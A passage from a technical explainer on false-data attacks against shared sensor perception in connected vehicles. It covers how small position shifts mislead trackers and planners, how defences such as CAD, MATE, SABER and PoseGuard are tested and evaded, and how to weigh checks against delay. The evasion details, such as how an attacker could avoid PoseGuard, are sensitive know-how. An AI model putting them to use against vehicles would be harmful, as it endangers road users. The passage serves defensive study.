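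Eight of the scenarios came from Mcity, a mock town for testing vehicles, where the researchers drove three cars fitted with lidar. They later emulated the attacks on the recorded data using the driving software Baidu Apollo, so no moving car received false data.

In one scenario, the victim was turning right on a green light while the attacker waited on another road, more than 30 metres away. With early fusion, the attacker couldn't easily place a phantom obstacle directly in front of the victim, so it invented a moving vehicle whose path crossed the victim's. This phantom vehicle appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, which was enough to make Apollo stop and give way. With intermediate fusion, the attacker could place a phantom obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

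In another scenario, the victim was pulling out of a parking place as a vehicle approached from behind. With early fusion, the attack hid that vehicle for the first 45 frames and failed in the last five, when the vehicle had moved further from the attacker. By then the victim had committed itself and it was too late to avoid the vehicle, so Apollo reported a collision even though the attack hadn't worked in every frame.

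### Moving a real vehicle by half a metre

Any honest vehicle that can see a phantom vehicle's reported position can expose it, because the road there is empty. An attacker can avoid this by placing the phantom where no other vehicle can see. But Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that such places tend to be far from the victim, often several lanes away, where a false vehicle seldom affects the victim's driving. That is probably too general. The pedestrian in FHWA's demonstration was hidden but directly in the car's path, as is a vehicle stopped behind a lorry.

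Their own attack makes a real vehicle, which the victim may be able to see clearly, appear in the wrong place, but never more than half a metre from its true position in any frame. If the vehicle is 2 metres wide and the false data move it half a metre sideways, the false outline still covers three-quarters of the true one. Positions reported by two cars sharing unaltered data might differ by nearly as much, and existing cross-checks mostly miss the shift.

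In intermediate fusion, a neural network combines features from the car's own sensors with features sent by other agents, and produces a single position for each object. The car doesn't first locate the object from its own data and then compare the result with what the others report. False shared data can therefore make the car misplace an object in plain view that it would have located correctly by itself.

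The researchers first tested single frames, with random shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. They counted a shift as successful if the detected outline and the false position overlapped on more than half the total area they covered. Shifts succeeded in 75 to 94% of simulated cases, depending on the network, and in 76% of cases from a set of real recordings. One to three honest vehicles near the target reduced the accuracy of the shift only slightly.

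The attack also worked when the victim's car used a different kind of perception network from the attacker's, succeeding in 87.5% of cases. Such mixed systems translate every vehicle's features into a common form, and the translation preserved the false position. Buying equipment from different manufacturers may therefore give less protection than expected.

### How half a metre becomes a lane change

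False shared data becomes dangerous in the software that runs after perception. A half-metre error in one frame has little effect on a car's driving, but a tracker links each vehicle's positions from frame to frame to estimate its speed and direction. A predictor extends this movement a few seconds ahead, and a planner chooses a path that stays clear of the other vehicles' predicted paths.

Suppose the victim and another car are driving side by side in lanes whose centres are 3.5 metres apart. False data make the other car appear 0.17 metres closer in the first frame, 0.33 metres closer in the second and half a metre closer in the third, with a tenth of a second between frames. A tracker that accepts these positions would calculate that the other car is moving sideways at about 1.7 metres a second. It would then predict that, two seconds later, the car will be 3.8 metres from its true path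 and in the victim's lane. Most of that error comes from the false speed, which adds 1.7 metres for every second of prediction.

A single large error would have less effect than a series of small ones. To appear in the victim's lane for one frame, the other car would have to move sideways at 35 metres a second (126 kilometres an hour). A tracker compares each detection with the vehicle's predicted position, so it would probably treat this one as a separate object, which would disappear in the next frame. Small errors in the same direction pass that comparison every time. The smoothing that trackers use to reduce noise doesn't remove them either, because errors that keep growing in one direction look just like movement.

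Zhang, Zhang and Mao measured this growth over attacks lasting three frames. Shifts of up to half a metre per frame led to about 1.4 metres of accumulated tracking error, and the predicted path was then wrong by about 3 to 5 metres on average over the next two seconds. They also report average deviations of almost 10 metres when the attacker can read the inner workings of the victim's predictor, though the median deviation in that case was only about 3 metres.

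Earlier research found the same weakness in cars that don't share sensor data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists a 2020 attack that altered only a few camera frames and caused lasting tracking errors. Shared perception lets an attacker cause such errors by radio, without touching the victim's car or shining anything at its sensors.

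A less sensitive predictor would be harder to fool, but the car would react later when another driver really did cut in, because a real lane change also begins with a drift of half a metre.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong action

A wrong prediction matters only if it changes the plan. The researchers counted a case as dangerous if the other vehicle's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. They chose cases in which the two vehicles started no more than 10 metres apart. Most simulated cases met this condition, 102 out of 120. The table shows how often the attack made the prediction dangerous:

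| What the attacker knows about the victim's predictor | Simulated traffic | Recorded real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Its inner workings | 25–46% | 11% |
| Only its answers to test inputs | 19–28% | 7% |
| Nothing, so it prepares the attack on a different predictor | 38–50% | 9% |

The last row is closest to the assumed attacker and has the highest rates in simulation. The victim's predictor in those tests was especially sensitive to small irregularities in a vehicle's movement, so the choice of predictor can matter more than what the attacker knows about it. The rates were much lower in the 45 cases from real recordings, where the vehicles also tended to pass at a greater distance. This small sample suggests that the simulated rates overstate the danger.

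These tests replayed recorded traffic, so the victim couldn't react. The researchers therefore also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the victim perceived, planned and drove in every frame. In 12 runs, the false data shifted the apparent position of a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked needlessly in nine of them. It lost 11.7 kilometres an hour on average, about half its speed, within one second. That is firm braking, though less than half of what most cars can manage on a dry road. In the worst run, it slowed from at least 22 kilometres an hour to 6.5 on a clear road.

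In the other ten runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the victim's lane, but the false data showed it out of the way. The victim braked late in four of these runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst run, the victim kept driving at 22 kilometres an hour until it was about 60 centimetres, or a tenth of a second, from a collision, and could not stop safely.

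Needless braking was the more frequent result, but late braking can be far more harmful. By the figures in the lorry example, one collision is as bad as fifty needless stops. An attacker could use the first attack more often, because cars drive alongside one another all the time, whereas the second needs a real obstacle that only just blocks the lane.

There were so few runs that, if they were a random sample of such situations, the true rate of needless braking could be anywhere from about 43 to 95%, and the rate of late braking from about 12 to 74%. The victim also shared data only with the attacker, so no accurate data from a third car contradicted the false position.

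### How far the results apply to real roads

All the driving tests were low-speed simulations. The software came from academic projects, and manufacturers may have defences they haven't published. The attack also needs a suitable vehicle close to the victim, and it can fail because the attacker has to guess how the victim's software will respond.

The attack assumes access to the perception network, which may be hard to get in practice. Researchers can freely open an academic network, but a manufacturer may encrypt the copy in its cars. But an attacker who extracts the network once can use it against every car that shares it, and the test with mixed networks suggests that the attacker may not need an exact match.

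The attack also relies on modular driving software, in which separate programs do the tracking, prediction and planning. Some newer systems use a single network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao didn't test these. Such a network also has to infer from successive frames where other vehicles are heading, so it might make similar mistakes, but nobody has measured how large they would be.

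The 2023 and 2026 studies report no attack of this kind on a public road, and the documents from FHWA, USDOT and the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium don't either. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are difficult, because so few cars act on other vehicles' detections that one would expect no reports even if attacks were easy. A successful attack might also go unrecognised, because a car that brakes for a phantom lane change behaves much like one whose own sensors have made a mistake.

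## How well do cross-checks catch false sensor data?

An attacker with a valid certificate can sign false data, so the receiver has to check the data as well as the signature. Most proposed defences compare one vehicle's report with other vehicles' reports or with what the receiver can see. These cross-checks work well against crude lies but much less well against small ones, and they sometimes flag honest vehicles.

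### What signatures and secure hardware prove

A signature identifies the sender and shows that nobody changed the message on the way. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can also certify which program ran and that nobody tampered with it. If cars ran their perception software inside one, an attacker could not easily edit a feature map before signing it. But Zhang and colleagues consider such hardware difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Zhang, Zhang and Mao add that the certification takes too long for real-time messages. Even perfect hardware would process false returns that an attacker injected into the lidar with a laser.

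Vehicle standards also let a car that receives implausible messages send a misbehaviour report with the evidence to a central authority, which investigates and can revoke the sender's credentials. In the American design, the authority distributes a list of revoked certificates, which protects other cars only once they have downloaded it. The European design relies mainly on refusing the sender new certificates, so the sender can keep using those it has already stored, possibly for weeks. Revocation limits how long an attacker can lie, but it comes far too late for a receiver that must decide within 100 milliseconds.

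### Comparing maps of free space

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence alongside their 2023 attacks, called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each car uses its own lidar to map the road around it. It discards the points where the laser hit the ground, groups the rest into objects and marks their outlines as occupied. It marks the road between the scanner and the nearest object in each direction as free. It marks everything else as unknown, including areas behind an object or more than about 50 metres away.

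The cars broadcast these maps, which are only about 10 kilobytes each and include each object's movement so that a receiver can correct for scans made at slightly different times. The receiver first marks a place as unknown if one car's map shows it as free and another's shows it as occupied, unless its own map covers that place, in which case it trusts its own sensors. It then merges the maps and compares them with the objects that collaborative perception has detected. An attacker may have invented a vehicle if one is detected where the merged map shows free road, or erased one if the map shows an occupied patch with no detected vehicle.

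An attacker can send a false map to match its false data, but an honest map of the same spot will still contradict the result. CAD therefore needs only one honest vehicle that can see the spot to detect the conflict, although identifying the attacker by majority vote requires more honest vehicles than attackers. In simulated scenarios with three to five connected cars, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be much lower on a road where few cars share data.

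CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate below 3%. When the attacker targeted a single vehicle, CAD flagged the right spot in 81 to 84% of scenarios. It was less accurate with pedestrians, who take up so little space that a fake one creates a conflict not much larger than the ordinary errors in the maps. The false positive rate for pedestrians was about 12 percentage points higher. The whole process took 92 milliseconds on an in-car computer, which just fits into a 100-millisecond round but not a 50-millisecond one.

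### Comparing results with and without partners

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called ROBOSAC that tests partners in groups. A car first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then adds data from a random group of partners, detects objects again and compares the two results. It accepts the group if the results are similar enough and otherwise tries another. A larger group gives a better picture but is more likely to include an attacker, so finding an acceptable one can take longer.

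ROBOSAC assumes that the car's own sensors are reliable. It also has to be given the probability that a partner is malicious, which *CP-uniGuard* (2025) notes is usually unknown. Yu and colleagues found that, with five vehicles, ROBOSAC needed about seven comparisons per round on average and 46 in the worst case.

The method measures similarity by dividing the number of objects that appear on both lists by the total number of distinct objects across the two. If both lists contain the same 20 vehicles and an attacker adds a phantom vehicle to one list, the similarity is 20/21, or about 95%. The car can't reject every group whose similarity falls to 95%, because honest partners also add vehicles that the car couldn't see itself.

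Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ROBOSAC with a similarity threshold of 30% in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*. It rejected fewer than 6% of the attackers that tried to invent or erase one to three vehicles, and it rejected honest partners about as often, so a rejection was almost no evidence of an attack.

### Comparing feature maps

When cars share feature maps, the receiver can measure how far one partner's numbers are from the rest. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests each partner separately in two ways. One test measures how well the objects detected with the partner's data match those the car detects alone. In the other, a neural network trained on honest data reconstructs the partner's contribution, and a large error suggests that the contribution is abnormal. A statistical correction limits the false alarms from running many tests at once.

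LUCIA, another defence, totals the differences between feature maps to give each partner a trust score, and partners with low scores have less influence on the merged picture. CP-Guard+ also uses distances between features to separate malicious partners from honest ones. These methods need a trustworthy reference, usually the receiver's own features, and they work best against a single attacker. *GLST* (2026) reports that LUCIA did well against one attacker but much worse against several, because their false features can support one another. With two attackers, the average trust score was 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for malicious ones.

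LUCIA's success also depends on how much of the map the attacker changes. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, it caught 91% of attackers that altered the whole map to erase one vehicle. When attackers altered only the area around the target, LUCIA flagged 25 to 31% of them, but also 27 to 28% of honest agents.

### Trust scores that build up over time

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes a method that collects evidence over many rounds. Each agent sends its position, the objects it is tracking and an estimate of the area it can see, which it calculates by tracing its laser beams to whatever blocks them. A central computer uses this to predict which objects the agent should have reported. Matches raise the agent's trust score, while missing or unsupported objects lower it. The estimate of the visible area is needed so that an agent doesn't lose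 trust for missing a car hidden behind a lorry.

MATE also keeps a trust score for each object and gives less weight to agents with low trust scores. It requires a trustworthy central computer and enough honest agents looking at the same places, but no particular agent has to be honest. In simulation, it identified compromised agents with nearly 90% accuracy.

An attacker can keep a high trust score by lying about only one object. Suppose an agent reports on 20 objects in each of ten rounds and lies about the same one every time. It has 190 correct reports and 10 false ones. A simple trust score adds one to each count to represent initial uncertainty, then divides the correct count by the total, giving 191/202, or about 95%. An honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have the same score. Watching for longer doesn't help, because correct reports accumulate along with the lies.

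Liu, Wang and colleagues address this with SABER, which separately scores an agent's reports on each suspicious object. In the example, the agent's score for the disputed object would be 1/12, or 8%. SABER caps overall trust in the agent at the lowest of these scores, so correct reports about other objects can't make up for false reports about one. It checks each report only against other agents' reports, so an agent can't corroborate its own false reports.

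MATE and SABER differed most when attackers added one false vehicle to a shared list of objects. MATE flagged 11% of the attackers and 10% of honest agents, while SABER flagged all of the attackers and 5.6% of honest agents. When attackers erased one vehicle, MATE flagged 97% of them and SABER flagged 90%, but MATE also flagged over four times as many honest agents as SABER did.

SABER needs time to gather evidence, and these attacks lasted ten rounds, or about a second. A false report that lasts only one or two rounds may end before SABER reacts, and an attacker can also keep switching targets. SABER also isn't designed to notice small shifts in position. It treats two outlines as the same object if their overlap is at least 30% of the area they cover together. If an attacker shifts the reported position of a 2-metre-wide car half a metre sideways, the overlap is still 60%, so SABER would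 count the false position as agreement.

### When the receiver's own data may be false

Most of these methods rely on the receiver's own sensors, but an attacker can corrupt those too. Yu and colleagues therefore compare the objects detected in each round with those detected in the previous one. In their tests, the similarity was about 80% without an attack and rarely exceeded 30% during one.

When the similarity drops too far, the method splits the vehicles, including the receiver's own, into two groups. It merges the data within each group and compares each result with the last trusted round. Every vehicle in a group that passes gets a point. If a group containing an attacker always fails, attackers never get points, while honest vehicles eventually do as the groups change.

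The share of checks that pass also helps estimate how many attackers there are. A random group has roughly a 1 in 2 chance of excluding one attacker, a 1 in 4 chance of excluding two and a 1 in 8 chance of excluding three. If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers. The method then uses Bayes' rule to estimate which vehicles they are.

The cross-checking method assumes that the first round was correct and that at least one vehicle is honest. With five vehicles, it found every attacker within two to four rounds on average, using about 2.5 checks per round. In one setting, it misclassified 6% of honest vehicles. Larger groups need many more rounds, about 100 with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten rounds a second, that would take about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds respectively, and the car would have passed the junction long before then.

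The attacks in these tests disrupted the whole scene and, in one of the systems, cut detection accuracy from about 80% to below 20%. A single phantom would be much harder to notice because, in a scene with about 20 vehicles, it would lower the similarity between rounds only from 80% to about 77%.

### Why small shifts escape

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested several of these defences against their own attack, which shifts a real vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre per round. They set each defence's threshold to flag 5% of clean test cases. In simulated traffic, CAD caught 5 to 13% of the attacks. MADE and LUCIA caught 5 to 9%, hardly more than the 5% they would have caught by flagging cases at random at the same rate.

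CAD misses these shifts because it ignores conflicts smaller than about two or three square metres, to allow for the fact that even maps from honest vehicles never line up perfectly. An invented car covers roughly ten square metres of free road, but moving a 4-metre-long car half a metre sideways creates a conflict of at most two square metres. CAD detected larger shifts more easily. When the attackers moved vehicles by 0.5 to 2 metres, it caught 47 to 73% of the simulated attacks, but only about 22% of those in recordings of real traffic, where its maps were less accurate.

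Defences that compare whole feature maps fail because the attack changes less than 0.3% of the map, so the difference almost disappears when averaged over the whole area. LUCIA's average trust score for the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to noticeably reduce the attacker's influence.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own defence, PoseGuard, examines individual objects instead. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's planned path, and compares each object's position from collaborative perception with its position from the car's own sensors. It compares the vehicles' features in the small area around the object only if the two positions disagree. This takes less than 5 milliseconds. PoseGuard caught 58 to 84% of the half-metre attacks in simulated traffic and 49 to 53% in the recordings.

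PoseGuard mainly detects how strongly the attacker has amplified its features. In the simulated tests, the attacker multiplied its features by two or three to outweigh the honest vehicles, which is obvious when the comparison covers only one object. In the simulated tests with larger shifts, an attacker that skipped the amplification and subsequent fine-tuning was caught only 9 to 15% of the time. Its attack still succeeded in 42 to 68% of cases, compared with 75 to 94% for the full version. An attacker that knows about PoseGuard could therefore skip these steps to become much harder to catch, though its attack would fail more often.

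### Most alarms could be false

Most reports of a vehicle behind the lorry were false because vehicles there were rare, and most alarms about attackers can be false for the same reason. Suppose that one partner in 10,000 is malicious, and that a check flags 80% of malicious partners and 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 partners, it will flag on average 0.8 malicious partners and about 500 honest ones, so only about 0.16% of flagged partners will be malicious.

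A flag multiplies the odds that a partner's data is false by 16 (0.80/0.05), but those odds start very low. For half of all flags to be correct, the check could flag at most about one in 12,500 honest partners. SABER flagged no honest agents before the attack in one set of tests, but about 350 cases are far too few to establish a rate that low.

Experiments usually include far more attackers than real traffic is likely to. In the SABER tests, one of the three to five agents in each scene was an attacker. If one partner in four were malicious, the same flag would be right 84% of the time. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tested a detector for faulty traffic-signal agents with 10 to 30% of the agents compromised. The detector was given the exact share and flagged that share of agents, which a detector in a real city couldn't do.

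The calculation also works only if both rates refer to partners, and many published rates don't. The table shows what the false positives were a share of in several tests, mostly in simulation:

| Defence | False data | Attacks or attackers caught | False positives | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Vehicles invented or erased | 91.5% | Under 3% | Results across whole lidar images |
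| CAD | Vehicles moved up to half a metre | 5–13% | 5% | Clean test cases |
| PoseGuard | Vehicles moved up to half a metre | 58–84% | 5% | Clean test cases |
| MATE | One vehicle added to an object list | 11% | 10% | Honest agents |
| SABER | One vehicle added to an object list | 100% | 5.6% | Honest agents |
| Yu and colleagues' method | Features that disrupt the whole scene | 100% | 0–6% | Honest vehicles |

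CAD's rate also covers its search for ordinary perception mistakes, so it isn't the share of honest partners that CAD would flag. Even a low false-alarm rate per test case can also produce frequent alarms when checks are repeated. If a car checked one nearby object ten times a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would average one false alarm every two seconds.

Requiring several flags in a row would help if honest errors were independent. Three independent flags with a likelihood ratio of 16 each would raise the probability of an attacker from 0.01% to 29%. But a lasting fault, such as a misaligned sensor, can cause the same conflict round after round.

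A flag can therefore justify briefly relying less on a partner's data, but it is a poor reason to revoke the partner's certificate. With the figures above, revoking certificates after a single flag would take them from about 625 honest partners for each attacker. The authority that receives misbehaviour reports needs much stronger evidence before it revokes a certificate, such as independent reports from different places.

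### The lone honest witness

In the lorry example, no other car can see the spot, so none can confirm the sender's report. Their maps all mark the spot as unknown, so CAD finds no conflict and raises no alarm, whether the reported vehicle is real or invented. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that the report is true.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao describe an earlier attack, Pretend Benign, that places false objects in such blind spots. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) extends it to victims whose perception software the attacker can neither inspect nor query. The paper also proposes a defence that uses both consistency over time and each sender's history, but a good history can't confirm a new report from a blind spot.

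An honest car's report is more likely to look fabricated if another car has looked at the same spot and missed the object, because that car may mark the road as free. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SABER may be unable to resolve a conflict when only one honest agent can see the object. If an honest agent and an attacker contradict each other and have similar records, their reports don't show which one is lying.

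*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), by the same team, creates disagreements between honest cars using objects that a lidar detector recognises as a car from the side but tends to miss from behind. One such object consists of two car-sized panels with a gap between them, so laser beams from behind pass straight through. A car following the object reports nothing there, while cars to the side report a vehicle. The defence then flags the car that disagrees with the others, although no car has sent false data.

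The most effective object in simulation was a car body with a reshaped rear. It caused MATE to distrust the targeted honest car in 88% of scenarios, compared with 13% when an ordinary car was in its place. When the researchers inserted the object into recordings of real traffic, the figures were 55% and 28%. They also built two full-size prototypes, including the one with panels, and tests with a real lidar confirmed that each looked like a car from only one side.

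Defences that detect small lies are generally easier to turn against honest vehicles. ROBOSAC largely resisted this attack, but only because a disagreement about one object hardly affects its comparison, and it misses single phantom objects for the same reason. When the researchers excluded the targeted honest car from every round, average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell by 5 to 11 percentage points.

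One proposal is for each car to run the same defence on its own data and mark any suspicious region as uncertain. Other cars then ignore that region when they calculate trust, which reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100%. But those cars may also leave the region out of the shared picture. If it contains the only view of a vehicle behind a lorry, the honest car that saw the vehicle stays trusted, but the approaching car may never be warned.

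## What should an agent check when time is short?

A car that receives an unconfirmed report about a blind spot can check it by edging sideways to see past a lorry, waiting for a few more lidar frames or querying a roadside camera. Each check can give the car more information but delays its decision.

### When a check is worth the delay

In the lorry example, a tenth of senders always reported "vehicle", so the report raised the probability of a stopped vehicle to only 0.87%. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 50, driving on has an expected loss of 50 × 0.0087 = 0.43, compared with 1 for stopping. With a perfect check, the car stops only when a vehicle is there, so its expected loss is about 0.009 plus the loss from the delay. Checking is the best choice if the delay adds a loss of less than about 0.43.

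At probability p, a perfect check is worth min(50p, 1) − p, which is 0.05 at a probability of 0.1%, 0.98 at 2% and 0.5 at 50%. The value is highest at 2%, where stopping and driving on are equally good. A car that is nearly sure which action is right should rarely spend time checking.

An imperfect check can be worth almost as much as a perfect one. Suppose the car can get a reading that detects 95% of vehicles and raises a false alarm at 1% of empty spots. Acting on that reading has an expected loss of 0.04, so the reading is worth a delay that adds up to 0.39 to the loss. Much weaker evidence may be worth nothing. If a reading could at most double the odds of a vehicle being there, the probability would rise from 0.87% to no more than 1.7%, and the car would keep driving whatever the reading showed.

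It is often better to start with a quick, imperfect check. If the 95% reading shows an empty spot, the probability that a vehicle is there falls to 0.04%, and a perfect check afterwards is worth only 0.02. If the reading shows a vehicle, the probability rises to 45%, and the car should brake while it looks again.

Software agents can do the same calculation, measuring losses in minutes. Suppose an agent receives the report "the tests pass", which is wrong 5% of the time, and could rerun the tests in two minutes. A bug takes 20 minutes to fix now or three hours to fix later. The expected loss is nine minutes if the agent goes ahead (5% of three hours) and three minutes if it reruns the tests (two minutes plus 5% of 20), so it should rerun them.

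### As the car gets closer

Near the lorry, a check can finish too late to be useful. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The table shows the value of a perfect half-second check if the car keeps its speed until the check is finished. It assumes that the harm from a collision is proportional to the square of the speed, as kinetic energy is.

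| Distance when the check starts | Distance left when it ends | Speed on reaching a stopped vehicle | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 18 metres | Car stops in time | 0.43 |
| 20 metres | 13 metres | 11 km/h | 0.40 |
| 15 metres | 8 metres | 32 km/h | 0.25 |
| 10 metres | 3 metres | 44 km/h | 0.09 |
| 7 metres | None | 50 km/h | 0 |

The same check loses almost all its value within about 15 metres, which the car covers in just over a second. The car therefore has to decide early whether to check, because if it waits until the report looks urgent, it may have no useful check left.

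### How many frames are enough

A car that watches the spot over several frames also has to decide when to stop watching. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for this. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive. It accepts the claim when the product reaches an upper limit, rejects it at a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation.

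The limits depend on the error rates the observer will tolerate. For a 1% chance of missing a vehicle and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the upper limit is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower limit is 1/99. If each frame doubles the ratio, it reaches 64 after six frames and 128 after seven. The car therefore needs seven frames, which take 0.7 seconds at ten frames a second, and it travels about 10 metres in that time.

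Seven frames is optimistic, because in practice some frames will point to the wrong answer. Suppose each frame shows a vehicle two-thirds of the time when one is there and one-third of the time when the spot is empty. Each frame then either doubles or halves the odds, and the test takes about 21 frames on average, or 2.1 seconds. Fixing the number of frames in advance would take more than 40 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent observations, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

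Equal error rates of 1% don't suit the car at the lorry, however, because missing a vehicle is much worse than stopping for nothing. The car starts with a 0.87% probability that a vehicle is there, and it should stop if that rises above 2%. Two frames that each double the odds raise the probability to 3.4%, so the car should start braking after 0.2 seconds. If the deadline arrives first, the car has to act on its current estimate.

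Wald's calculation also fails if the errors in different frames are correlated. A reflection that looks like a bumper in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Suppose the readings are normally distributed and the errors in any two frames have a correlation of 0.5. Seven frames then provide only as much evidence as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent frames. The likelihood ratio is about 3.4 instead of 128, so a car that started from even odds should be 77% sure, not 99%.

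More frames hardly help. With this correlation, even an endless series provides only as much evidence as two independent frames, so if each frame seems to double the odds, the true ratio can never exceed 4. A car that treats the frames as independent will still pass the limit of 99 and become confident without enough evidence. It would do better to use the time to check a different sensor or angle, whose errors are less likely to match those in the existing frames.

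### Checking a few reports at random

Checks can also deter lies, even if the receiver checks only some reports or finishes checking after it acts. Suppose a sender gains g from a successful lie and incurs a penalty L if the receiver catches it. If the receiver catches a lie with probability q, the sender's expected gain from lying is (1 − q)g − qL, which is negative when q is greater than g/(g + L).

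A large penalty for lying can replace a lot of checking. If getting through the junction first is worth 5 cents and the penalty is $5, lying is unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds about 1%. With a penalty of only 5 cents, that chance would have to exceed 50%.

Imperfect checks weaken the deterrent because they miss some lies and penalize some honest senders. If a check catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, the receiver has to check about 1.3% of reports instead of 1% to deter lying, and honest senders lose about a third of a cent per report on average. A check that flagged honest reports as often as lies would not deter lying, however often the receiver used it.

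The receiver also needs a reason to keep checking. If the threat works and every sender is honest, each check wastes time, so a receiver that decides each time whether to check will stop, and senders will start lying again. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by fixing the rate of checks in the car's software and telling other manufacturers.

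These checks and penalties won't deter a saboteur. If a saboteur values a crash at $1 million and the largest penalty anyone can collect is $10,000, the chance of catching it would have to exceed 99% to deter it. It also needs only one successful lie, and a receiver that checks 1.3% of reports will almost certainly miss that lie.

Random checks can identify saboteurs that keep lying. *Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models saboteurs as teams that misreport their actions at a fixed rate, whatever the incentives. Supervisors check reports at random. Because these checks are sometimes wrong, a supervisor counts a team's failed checks over many rounds and excludes the team only if it fails too often.

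Suppose a supervisor checks a tenth of reports, using a check that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest reports. If a Byzantine team lies half the time, the supervisor records a failure in about 4% of its rounds, compared with 0.5% for an honest team. Excluding any team with at least three failures in 100 rounds would remove about 1% of honest teams and miss one Byzantine team in five. At ten rounds a second, 100 rounds take ten seconds, which is far too long for one encounter at a junction.

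### Senders that expect a check

A sender that knows about the checks may change what it sends. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) study a sender that always wants the receiver to choose wrongly. The sender observes which of two states holds and reports either one. An imperfect lie detector raises an alarm more often for lies than for true reports, and the receiver acts on both the report and the alarm.

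An aggressive detector flags true reports more often than it misses lies, and a conservative one does the reverse. When both kinds of wrong action are equally harmful to the receiver and the model has a single equilibrium, the sender tells the truth at least half the time if the detector is aggressive and at most half the time if it is conservative.

A sender can report more truthfully without leaving the receiver better informed. An aggressive lie detector often flags honest reports, and a receiver that then believes the opposite is wrong, which is what the sender wants. In numerical tests, the receiver did best when the detector missed lies exactly as often as it flagged true reports. A more accurate detector never hurt the receiver, but it sometimes helped the sender too.

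If one state is much more likely than the other, as in the lorry example, the receiver may do best to ignore both the report and a lie detector's alarm. Suppose the sender always reports "clear", and the car's detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of true reports. An alarm multiplies the odds of a vehicle by 16, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 1.6%, so the car still drives on.

Cheaper checks can also lead a sender to disclose less. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a sender that wants its audience to accept a proposal and pays more to disclose more information. Each receiver sees the disclosure and can then pay to learn the truth. Like the car, it checks when the truth is worth more to it than the check costs.

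When checks become easier, the sender may disclose less and let the receivers find out for themselves. This can benefit the sender, because some receivers who would have refused the proposal will discover that it is good. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that in other cases the sender and the receivers both end up worse off. The receivers check more often but are less well informed, because their extra checks don't make up for what the sender withholds.

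Checking does better in other models. Lukyanov and Safaryan describe one by Yang in which making verification easier or more effective never makes the final decision less accurate, at least when all states are equally likely. But disclosure uses none of the sender's resources in that model. On the road, sending detailed data takes bandwidth, so a car might well send less to neighbours that can look for themselves, unless a standard requires it to share.

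Uncertainty about the checks could also make silence more attractive than partial disclosure. In *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026), the sender judges every disclosure by the worst thing the receiver might later learn. In the model, the receiver has nothing to verify if the sender discloses nothing, so silence avoids this risk. Full disclosure also avoids it, because the receiver has nothing more to learn.

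### Decisions to make before the encounter

An agent with 100 milliseconds to act has no time to work out what to do if a check is inconclusive. Its designer can choose a safe fallback action in advance for when the agent can neither trust a report nor check it in time. The right fallback depends on the situation, since stopping may be safe on a quiet street but is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

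The best fallback may be milder than stopping. Suppose slowing down near the lorry has a loss of 0.1 and avoids 80% of the harm from a possible collision. Slowing down is then better than driving on whenever the probability of a vehicle exceeds 0.25%. At 0.87%, the expected loss is 0.19 for slowing down, 0.43 for driving on and 1 for stopping. A car with no time to check should therefore slow down, but the report is too weak to justify stopping.

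Slowing down also leaves more time for a check, and it is reversible because the car can speed up again if the spot turns out to be empty. In the table above, a car that started its check 20 metres away was still moving at 11 kilometres an hour when it reached the stopped vehicle. If it had braked gently (at 3 metres per second squared) during the half-second check, it could have stopped with about 2.5 metres to spare. A software agent can take a reversible first step by working on a copy of the program until it has rerun the tests.

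The designer can also limit how much any one sender can change the plan. If the likelihood ratio of each sender's report is capped at 10, one report can't make the car at the lorry stop, but reports from two independent senders can. But the cap would also prevent the car from fully believing an honest car that was the only one to see the vehicle. The designer can instead limit the action, so that one unconfirmed report can slow the car but not stop it. This keeps some of the benefit of the honest car's report.

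The designer can set an order of authority for sources that disagree. A car might put its own emergency braking system first, then the right-of-way rules, and then requests from other vehicles. In joint action, all the agents need to know and follow the same order, because responses that are sensible individually can be disastrous in combination.

### Two safe plans that caused a collision

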